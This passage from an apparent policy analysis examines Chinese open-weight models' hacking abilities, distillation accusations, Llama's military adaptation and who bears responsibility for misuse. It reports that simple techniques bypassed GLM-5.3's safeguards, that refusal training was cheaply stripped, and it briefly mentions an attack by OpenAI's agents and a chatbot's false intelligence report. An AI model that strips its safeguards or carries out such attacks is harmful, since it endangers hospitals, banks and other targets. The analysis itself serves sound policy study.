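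The next summer, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Britain's involvement makes the result harder to dismiss as American promotion. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July.

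They used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and measures how far it can get from triggering a flaw to running its own commands on the machine. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The model starts with some access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

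| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws that led to running its own commands, out of 41 | 0 | Not given | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Full network attacks completed, out of 10 | 1 | Not given | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Shen writes that the results challenged Washington's anxiety about Chinese open models. They show a large gap, 32.2% against 76.2%, but the institutes had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers cannot do. Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The gap would probably be narrower for a criminal choosing between Kimi K3 and an American model.

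The average of 17 steps also hides the one attempt in which Kimi K3 completed the whole attack. A criminal can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

One success in ten gives only a very rough estimate of the true rate, which could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. The simulation was also easier to attack than most real networks, because nobody was defending it and setting off alarms had no consequences. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in, and many hospital networks would fit that description.

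The institutes called their results preliminary. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot's Kimi K3 was hosted, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone.

### Zhipu's GLM-5.3

A stronger Chinese model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, followed three weeks later. On 14 August Zhipu, also called Z.ai, warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu then published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use. On 17 September CAISI concluded that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

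Anthropic's researchers also tested GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete exploits without human help, much like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders about five months earlier. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models.

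Anthropic competes with Zhipu, and American agencies had just accused Zhipu of copying American models, including Claude. Tests by an outside security company, Irregular, produced a similar but less dramatic result. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

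On 6 October, Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, wrote that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after Zhipu published the weights. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models, Blanco reports. The next day, CrowdStrike listed GLM-5.3 among the tools of the South Korean bank hacker, though only as an extra model. Lambert's point is still fair, but investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, so the lack of known attacks is weak evidence that there were none.

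In 2025 Lutnick cited DeepSeek's weakness as a reason to avoid Chinese AI, and in 2026 members of Congress cited GLM-5.3's strength as a reason to do the same. These arguments are compatible, since a model can be both easy to hijack and good at hacking. But if good and bad test results both count against Chinese models, the results have little effect on the conclusion. CNAS proposes judging Chinese systems by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones, which would at least allow a test to clear a model.

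### Distillation and what Beijing knew

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly extracted billions of tokens (word fragments) through millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to MeriTalk. The agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' AI strategy and said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it, Caixin Global (2026) reports.

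The agencies acknowledged that distillation is also an ordinary research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. They objected to companies extracting capabilities that American developers had restricted. Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, so billions is a small amount by comparison, but a strong model's worked answers can be far more useful than the same amount of ordinary text. The total alone does not show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from American ones.

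If the advisory is right, American companies have a grievance against the six developers, but the advisory gives E almost no support against A. The man in C would have attacked the hospital the same way whether the developer had invented its methods or copied them. The House committees tried to connect the two issues by arguing that a distilled model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. That is plausible, though Zhipu could have added safeguards of its own, and anyone with the weights could then have removed them.

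Beijing's "likely" awareness would also not be enough under Article 8, which would require the United States to show that Beijing instructed, directed or controlled the companies' conduct. Awareness would help more with a due diligence complaint, if Washington accepted that duty as binding.

### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint report with five findings. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote the foreword. The two men had opened the investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and added the food delivery company DoorDash in July.

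| Finding | Some of the evidence | Whom it mainly accuses |
|---|---|---|
| American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track | Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading repository | Nobody |
| Low cost, customisation and good performance drive adoption, and the United States lacks a competitive alternative | The best American open model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones | American industry and policy |
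| Much of China's apparent progress rests on American models, and American firms help supply training data | The September advisory; reported data sales of $500 million a year | Chinese developers, and some American firms |
| China deliberately uses open weights to make other countries dependent | State policy, investment and low prices | The Chinese government |
| The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave | Tests of GLM-5.3; less secure code after politically sensitive prompts | Chinese developers |

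None of the five blames Beijing for an attack that a stranger carried out with a downloaded model. The fourth accuses it of creating dependence, and the fifth concerns risks from the models themselves. The most direct accusation is in the foreword, where the chairmen write that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap." This accuses the government itself of using what was stolen, which goes further than the advisory the chairmen rely on. In that advisory, the agencies said that companies had copied the models and that the government probably knew.

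The evidence that companies use Chinese models is solid because it comes largely from the companies themselves. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb's Qwen-based assistant handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, and that another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had put 25 families of Chinese models to non-trivial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. Anysphere had built Composer 2, Cursor's main model, on a Moonshot AI model, and the public learned this only when an independent developer identified it. Bot Mutiny's case studies do not show that any of this use harmed anyone.

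The report comes closest to alleging third-party harm in its evidence about GLM-5.3. The committees cite the tests by Anthropic and the government, and add that someone could cut the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. They therefore have a reasonable complaint about Zhipu's decision to publish the model. To extend that complaint to Beijing, they would have to show that the Chinese government ordered the release or ignored a specific warning about it.

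An annex concerns Zhipu and the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force. If Zhipu built hacking tools for that force, China would be responsible for what its soldiers did with them, since an army is an organ of the state. But that would not make China responsible for the acts of a criminal who downloaded GLM-5.3.

### Chinese state support for open models

The chairmen base their case against the Chinese government partly on its support for AI companies. They note that the State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen say state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading developers withstand heavy losses.

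Other work supports part of this. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which low prices and published weights bring more users, who improve the models and attract still more users. The newsletter chinapolicy quotes a May 2026 report in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main journal, that praised open source as a way to "concentrate collective force". But MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, found that state support goes mainly to chips and software frameworks for building AI. Models benefit from a friendly environment but get much less direct support.

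WireScreen (2026), which traces Chinese company records, found that founders, technology platforms and the state all held stakes in each of five leading start-ups, in proportions that differed by company. The chairmen's statement that developers "increasingly" answer to Beijing is therefore hard to apply equally to all five.

Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to publish weights. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, places the growth of Chinese open models after two shocks in 2022, when the US restricted exports of advanced chips and OpenAI launched ChatGPT. A company that is short of chips and little known abroad can gain users quickly by letting them run its model on their own machines. The Chinese government may have encouraged releases that companies would have made anyway.

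Even if the Chinese government planned all of it, its support would not make China responsible for what strangers do with the models, just as arming the contras did not make the United States responsible for their abuses.

### The comparison with Huawei

The foreword compares Chinese AI models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which the House intelligence committee warned about in 2012. Small and rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI could be worse, because a company can rename a model and build it into other products, where it is much harder to find than a radio on a cell tower.

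The comparison has some basis in Chinese policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) writes that China's early approach to AI drew on its success with state-led development of 5G, in which Huawei and ZTE had advanced. The Composer 2 case also supports the chairmen's worry about hidden origins.

But a network operator continues to need parts and updates from its supplier, and an update gives the supplier a route into the equipment. A company can run a downloaded model without either. Bot Mutiny reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one. Beijing could stop future releases, and the chairmen cite reports that it has considered restricting access to the best models, but Airbnb could keep using its copy of Qwen to answer guests.

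Replacing a model may also be easier than replacing a radio. DoorDash told the committees that one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months to replace, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. Finding every Chinese component would be harder for companies. The committees propose a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. Cursor's customers would have learned about Moonshot from such a list. It would help investigators less, because criminals have no reason to fill it in honestly.

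The Huawei case is also a poor precedent for blaming a country for other people's attacks. The fear was that Beijing could use Huawei's equipment to spy on or disrupt American networks, so the suspected attacker was the supplier's own government. In the hospital case, the attacker has no connection to A's government.

### South Korea as an early warning

The chairmen give one example of real attacks. They write that "South Korea offers an early warning" and describe how an attacker used a Chinese penetration testing tool with a DeepSeek model against banks and other financial firms. This directly follows their account of GLM-5.3, so readers will probably take it as a warning about Chinese models.

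The breaches are weaker evidence about China than that order suggests. The attacker also used Grok and Claude Code, and investigators have not attributed all of the breaches to one person. The chairmen do not identify "the attacker" as the Chinese government when they describe the tools.

The banks had also left services unprotected, and the hacker did not break in through a Chinese model that a bank was using. If South Korea had barred its banks from using DeepSeek, the hacker could have attacked them in the same way. The case therefore gives little support to one of the report's main proposals, to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. It better supports the proposals to share threat information and strengthen defences, since a quick warning between banks could have helped.

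### Arguments against a ban

Companies use Chinese models because they are cheap and good. Roland Busch, the chief executive of the German company Siemens, saw "no disadvantages" in using them to train its industrial AI, according to Chen in *China's Open-Source AI Dominates Global Downloads, Threatens US Leadership*. In a letter to DoorDash quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), Garbarino and Moolenaar acknowledged the lower costs and the freedom to customise, but said that sensitive uses still need "appropriately tailored safeguards". Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies will always ignore security to save money.

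That reply is convincing for a model used in a power station, but less so for one that summarises complaints about holiday flats on an American server, where the objection about data no longer applies and a mistake would do little damage.

A wider ban would also leave American companies with worse options. The committees themselves report that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth. They want Washington to build an American alternative, and in September members of Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Until that alternative exists, a company that had to give up Qwen might have to pay more for a closed model or accept a weaker one. Security teams would also lose useful tools. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the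 attack by OpenAI's agents after commercial models had refused, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

The US Constitution would probably limit a general ban too. The government has wide freedom to decide what its own agencies buy, so the proposed ban on federal use is probably constitutional. A ban on private citizens downloading or sharing a model would be harder to defend, because courts have sometimes treated computer code as protected speech, and the Supreme Court held in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive foreign political propaganda.

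In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. Supporters of a ban on Chinese models can cite that ruling, but the Court relied on the danger that China would obtain data on TikTok's 170 million American users. Using downloaded weights removes that concern but not the other complaints about Chinese models. Banning a model for repeating Chinese propaganda would be much harder to defend, because the government would be restricting speech based on its content. Hacking ability would be a better reason, but a court might then ask why an equally capable American model was still allowed.

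Safeguards on American models can also be removed once a developer publishes the weights. Researchers stripped them from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. The House report gives a figure of $4,400, but the models differ too much for the prices to be comparable. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute treats removable safeguards as a problem with open-weight models in general, not just Chinese ones.

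The best reply is that Chinese open-weight models can currently do more harm than American ones. When CAISI tested GLM-5.3, no American developer had published the weights of a model as good at hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Zhipu, by contrast, gave selected security partners two weeks of early access and then released the weights to everyone. Zhipu should answer for that choice because it controlled how the model was released.

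But this reply supports a rule about dangerous abilities, and a model's country of origin is a poor guide to those. A ban on Chinese models would cover the one that answers Airbnb's guests, but not an American open-weight model with the same hacking skills as GLM-5.3 if someone published one next year.

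## Llama in Chinese military research, and Beijing's warnings about American models

The United States faced the risk of strangers misusing its own AI models before American officials began to worry about the same risk with Chinese models. In 2024, Meta's Llama still had more downloads than Qwen, and its users included Chinese military researchers.

### What the ChatBIT paper showed

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) that six Chinese researchers had built ChatBIT, a military chatbot, on Llama. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had trained Llama further on 100,000 military dialogue records so that it could process intelligence and answer operational questions. In their paper, they proposed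 using ChatBIT later for strategic planning and command decisions, but did not say whether it had been put into service.

The researchers said ChatBIT outperformed models about 90% as capable as GPT-4. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) identifies the comparison model as Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama. ChatBIT beat it on two measures of how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer. It also correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna got wrong. So training on military text helped with military questions, but these results do not show that ChatBIT comes close to GPT-4.

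Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens used to train most models. That is a weak reason for dismissing ChatBIT, because its makers started with a model that Meta had already trained.

Cheung describes a cheap method that Chinese researchers have used to adapt Llama, called low-rank adaptation. They leave the original weights alone and train a small correction to add to them. Many of the weight matrices in Llama's 13-billion-parameter version have 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26.2 million numbers each. The method replaces such a matrix W with:

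W + BA

If B has 5,120 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 5,120 columns, together they hold 81,920 numbers, so the researchers have to train only about 0.3% as many numbers as W contains.

Other Chinese papers studied uses closer to combat. Researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, had Llama 2 choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second AI system made adjustments during the fight. In one simulation, this raised the score for their jamming strategy by about 25–31%. Researchers at NORINCO, an arms maker, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises. Neither Cheung nor Reuters reports that anyone had used these systems in combat.

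### Meta's licence

Meta's terms prohibited military use and espionage. Molly Montgomery, the company's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy".

The ban was nearly impossible to enforce. Even if Meta had learned of the use, it would have needed a court with jurisdiction over a Chinese military institute, and a court order would not have removed the weights from the institute's computers. The public learned of ChatBIT because its makers published a paper, and a unit that kept its work secret would have faced little risk of Meta enforcing the licence against it.

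It is also unclear which version of Llama ChatBIT's makers used. Both accounts call it Llama 2, but Pomfret and Pang date its release to February 2023, and Cheung describes a model trained on one trillion tokens. Those details fit the first Llama, which Meta offered only to researchers who applied and somebody leaked online about a week later. If ChatBIT's makers used a leaked copy, Meta's decision to publish Llama 2 openly had nothing to do with ChatBIT, and Meta's position was a little closer to the NSA's after the theft of its exploit.

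Three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American national security work, although, as Fortune (2024) pointed out, its licence prohibited military use. A company can reasonably help one army and refuse another, but Meta could no longer present the ban as an objection to all military use.

### Whom the critics blamed

Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that Beijing was using Western technology to strengthen its armed forces while one of its generals called for UN limits on military AI. Cheung also criticised open release, calling the licence's restrictions "paper tigers" and urging stronger oversight of open models. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), from the Singaporean research school RSIS, put more emphasis on a gap in global governance, since international bodies were paying little attention to military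 uses of open models.

William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubted that anyone could keep China from getting access to American AI advances, because Chinese and American scientists work together so much. The Pentagon said that open models had benefits and drawbacks and that it would keep monitoring competitors' capabilities. China's Defence Ministry did not reply to Reuters.

Neither Cheung nor Reuters reports anyone arguing that the United States would be responsible for what the PLA did with Llama. That argument would be legally hard to make, because if Chinese officers used ChatBIT to plan an unlawful attack, the attack would be an act of China. The critics were also mostly worried about harm to the United States, so they had no reason to ask whether it owed anything to another victim.

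### Why Washington lets companies export weights

The American government had considered this danger before ChatBIT was reported. In July 2024, its telecommunications agency, NTIA, recommended monitoring open-weight models for signs of danger but not restricting them for the time being.

*Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of that NTIA study, acknowledges that some foreign actors were already experimenting with military uses of AI models, and that American developers could not tell when or how rival countries used their weights. Open weights could also undercut chip controls. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips partly to slow the training of strong models there, but a laboratory that downloads a finished American model does not need the chips that trained it.

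NTIA did not know how much open weights helped foreign militaries, which might have managed almost as well without them. OpenAI had told the agency that it and Microsoft could disrupt state hackers only because the hackers were using closed models. NTIA also concluded from this case that hackers might choose closed models even when open ones were available.

The agency also expected open models to benefit American influence. If other countries could use American ones, they might not want to spend the time and money to build their own, and developing countries might use fewer models from America's rivals.

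In January 2025, the Biden administration added an export control on the weights of only the most advanced closed models. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the control did not cover weights freely available to the public. This followed a long-standing practice in American export law of exempting most published technology and software.

Published models also affected which closed ones the government controlled. The rule applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, it excluded any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. This makes sense if training compute is a good guide to ability, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. But it also meant that one company could lift the controls on several others by publishing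 a model. If it published one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, its competitors' closed models trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be free to export.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Its AI Action Plan that July encouraged American developers to publish open models. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The announcement does not mention weights. A Chinese laboratory could therefore need American permission to rent chips abroad but not to download an American open-weight model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

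### Does permission make a state answerable?

The American government therefore lets companies publish weights even though it knows that foreign armies and criminals will use some of them. Under international law, this permission alone does not make the users' acts the government's own, and a state is generally responsible for helping another state's wrongful act only if it intended to help.

The NTIA study describes only a general risk, which is not enough for a due diligence claim, though a foreign victim could still quote it as proof that the US government knew about the danger. The study also counts in the government's favour, because officials looked into the danger and gave reasons for accepting it. Governments would have a good reason not to write such studies if victims could use them only as evidence of guilt.

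A more recent decision looks harder to defend. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August 2026 that American companies' open-weight models were exempt from the administration's new voluntary safety review of frontier models. A policy of monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them depends on that monitoring, which is most useful before a company publishes the weights. The exemption may have a good explanation, such as the weaker abilities of American open models, but the White House had no plans to publish the review's framework.

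Suppose an American company publishes a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 without first having the government test it, and the man in C uses it to attack E's hospital. E probably has no legal claim against the United States, but it could fairly ask why American officials had reviewed closed models and not this one.

The US government might reply that it has little power to stop the publication of model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should protect free expression anyway. This is a good reason for Congress to be careful, but it would not excuse the United States if it had broken an international obligation, because a state cannot justify a breach by citing its own law.

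### Chen Yixin names two American models

On 13 September 2026, China's intelligence chief, minister of state security Chen Yixin, published an article on AI risks in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the country's internet regulator. He listed six risks, beginning with hostile forces using AI to spread political rumours. The second was a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, and he cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of it.

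Chen wrote that some countries and organisations could now find many security flaws quickly and automate complex attacks, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) also found no example of an attack. Chen's article therefore warned about what the models could do and made no claim about forensic or legal attribution.

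Both models were closed. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview for defenders, as it explained in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected partners. All the partners named in IAPP's *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks* are American, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase.

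Chen's problem is therefore almost the opposite of E's. E worries because anyone can download the model, whereas China has reason to worry that American companies can use these models and Chinese companies cannot. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, had made this argument in June. According to *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026), he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not safely leave in American hands alone. Zhou's company sells protection against hackers, so it could gain from the alarm.

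If somebody used Mythos against a Chinese power company, the United States would be easier to hold to account than if they had used Llama, because Anthropic chooses who gets access and could identify the customer, and American investigators could demand Anthropic's records. The customer might also turn out to be Chinese. Martin notes that days before Chen's article, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese-speaking group was using Claude to look for unknown security flaws. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

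Chen also criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", which is hard to reconcile with his warning about infrastructure. If OpenAI published GPT-5.5-Cyber's weights, Chinese defenders could use them, but so could criminals who wanted to attack a Chinese power company. Those criminals can already download Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

### Swapping the countries

One way to test an accusation against a model's country of origin is to swap the two countries and ask whether the accuser would still accept it. Neither the American nor the Chinese government does very well on this test.

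| Accusation | Who makes it | What the accuser's own side has done |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can remove a published model's safeguards | The House committees, about GLM-5.3 | Washington lets American companies publish weights, and reportedly exempts those models from its review |
| Open weights make other countries dependent | The House committees, about China | NTIA counted foreign reliance on American models as a benefit |
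| A developer works with its country's military | The House committees, about Zhipu | Meta opened Llama to American national security work |
| The other country's models threaten infrastructure, even without a known attack | Chen, about Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber | The Communist Party's newspaper accused Washington of smearing Chinese AI companies |
| Governments use national security as an excuse to restrict technology | Chen and the party's newspaper, about the United States | Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models |

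The newspaper, People's Daily, had published a commentary, *开放共赢是人工智能发展的必由之路* (2026), a month before Chen's article. It described how Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, and praised open models because users can adjust their safety rules to suit their own needs. The House committees complain about the same feature because criminals can use it too.

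The American position is particularly inconsistent on dependence, since the committees accuse China of pursuing much the same result that NTIA hoped for. The committees could argue, perhaps rightly, that dependence on a democracy is less dangerous, but then they would be objecting to the Chinese government rather than to dependence itself.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because neither country has a single position. NTIA wrote its study under President Biden, while two Republican chairmen led the House investigation. A newspaper commentary is also not a statement by a Chinese minister. Comparing positions within one institution is fairer. The Commerce Department, which includes NTIA, BIS and CAISI, has left American companies free to export published weights, while its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

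American officials had good reason to worry about GLM-5.3, even if their accusations were inconsistent. If they wrote a rule about dangerous abilities, Beijing would find it harder to dismiss their concerns as a smear, but Washington would have to apply the rule to American developers too.

The countries in the ChatBIT case can also be reversed. Suppose the US Army built an intelligence tool on Qwen and used it to plan an unlawful strike. Few people would hold China responsible just because Alibaba had published the weights. Most would blame the United States, just as they would blame China if the PLA did the same with Llama.

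## How blaming a model's home country could harden rivalry

Blaming a model's home country can do damage even if the accuser would reject the same accusation against its own country. Suppose hackers use an open-weight model to shut down a power company, and nobody can find them. The model's country of origin may be one of the few things the public knows about the attack. A government that already distrusts that country might restrict the country's AI companies, and the country might retaliate or stop helping investigators. Each government would then know less about the next attack and have more reason to suspect the other.

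No known incident has gone through all five steps of this path.

| Step | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| Investigators identify the model, or another tool, before the operator | Yes, in South Korea |
| People describe the attack by the tool's nationality | Reporters and American lawmakers have, but the victims' governments mostly have not |
| A government restricts the home state's models because of the attack | Only as a proposal |
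| The home state retaliates or withholds evidence | It has answered accusations with words; withholding evidence after such an attack is conjecture |
| Officials read the next incident as hostile | Conjecture, with one similar case |

### From a tool's name to a restriction

A model is often easier to identify than the person using it, because a program has to specify which model it calls. CrowdStrike named DeepSeek as the South Korean bank hacker's main model a week after the first breaches became public. Two months later, the police do not appear to have caught anyone. The model is not always identified first, however. Dream found signs that the hackers in Taiwan's government systems were Chinese but could not identify their model. Ukraine named Qwen and a Russian group in the same notice.

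In South Korea, reporters were quicker than officials to mention the tool's country of origin. US House committees, rather than the South Korean government, presented the breaches as a warning about Chinese models. A model's home state may therefore have more to fear from its existing rivals than from the countries that are attacked.

The link from an attack to a restriction is weaker. Governments first restricted DeepSeek over data and censorship. According to Chen and colleagues, reports that Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models emerged in July 2026, shortly after Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. The new model, rather than an attack, seems to have prompted the idea. Almost 200 technology companies and investors, including the start-up investor Y Combinator, urged the government not to cut off access. Such opposition could keep an attack from leading to a restriction. The House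 committees did propose keeping Chinese models out of federal systems, but they gave so many other reasons that the South Korean breaches may have made no difference.

### How China has answered so far

China has answered American accusations mostly with its own, such as the complaint that Washington politicises technology. Chen Jing, the expert who had criticised America's closed approach to AI, also told Chen and colleagues that dividing technology communities would "create blind spots in global security defenses". Such blind spots are the main danger at this step, because Chinese officials have less reason to share evidence if they expect the United States to use it against China.

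However, China kept talking to the United States in September 2026. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The Chinese commentator 王 (2026) points out in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* that Chinese officials rejected the charge but still attended eight hours of talks in New York on 20 September. Six days later the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents. The United States tightened its limits on AI chip exports just before the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen in November, but the meeting went ahead. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new limits as a threat to the détente, but the limits had not ended it.

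This is evidence against the path, though copying a model is a less serious accusation than helping to kill hospital patients. China has sometimes stopped communicating after more serious events. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, of the American think tank IAPS, give examples in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. China didn't answer calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after two aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. It also didn't use a military telephone link in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. So the fourth step has precedents, but none began with a dispute about software.

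### The Chinese cargo ship

The closest thing to evidence for the last step is an incident unrelated to open-weight models. In the spring of 2026, during the conflict between the United States and Iran, an American military intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. According to 王's summary of a CNN investigation based on four sources, aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship. A senior analyst then reread the report and saw that it was baseless, and the military called off the operation.

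TechSpot's headline, *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*, overstates the facts. Boarding the ship would have caused a serious dispute, but China might not have responded with force. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson was not aware of the incident.

There was also no earlier quarrel over a model's origin in this case, but it shows that officials can act on a specific, plausible and false claim when it fits what they expect of a rival. After a cyberattack, the claim that "the hackers used a Chinese model" would be specific and true, which might make people even less likely to check whether the model's origin is evidence of who the hackers were.

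Nobody can estimate the probability of the whole path reliably, but invented numbers show why the number of attacks matters. Say that investigators identify a foreign model first, and that each of the other four steps then follows the one before it half the time. The chance of reaching the end is:

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16

That is reassuring for any one attack, but if 32 such attacks happened in a year, an average of two would complete the path. Once one had, the chance of each step would probably rise above one half, because officials on both sides would be quicker to suspect each other.

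### Whom people blame when an AI does harm

Public opinion could push governments further in this direction or restrain them. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments, each with 50 to 160 British and American participants. Participants judged an invented case in which an AI hacked bank accounts, scoring each party from 0 to 100 for how far it had caused the harm, deserved blame and could have foreseen the result. The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself.

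| What happened | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking, participants blamed the person more than the AI whether or not the AI had specified the crime. People put most of the blame on a person who chose the crime even if an AI carried it out, so they don't simply blame whoever is closest to the harm.

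The fourth experiment added the developer. In one version, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants rated this developer and the user who had ordered the theft about equally as causes of it, but blamed the user more. They thought the developer was better able than the user to foresee the harm. Participants judged the developer similarly in the other version, where it had skipped the tests. Adding the developer lowered the user's scores, especially when the user had asked only for money, but hardly changed the AI's.

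This result shows that people readily blame a party far back in the chain, so in the hospital case they might blame A's company even with the man in C under arrest. It is unknown whether they would also blame A's government. The developer in the story had ignored or skipped a test, so the result applies less to a company that tested its model carefully before publishing it.

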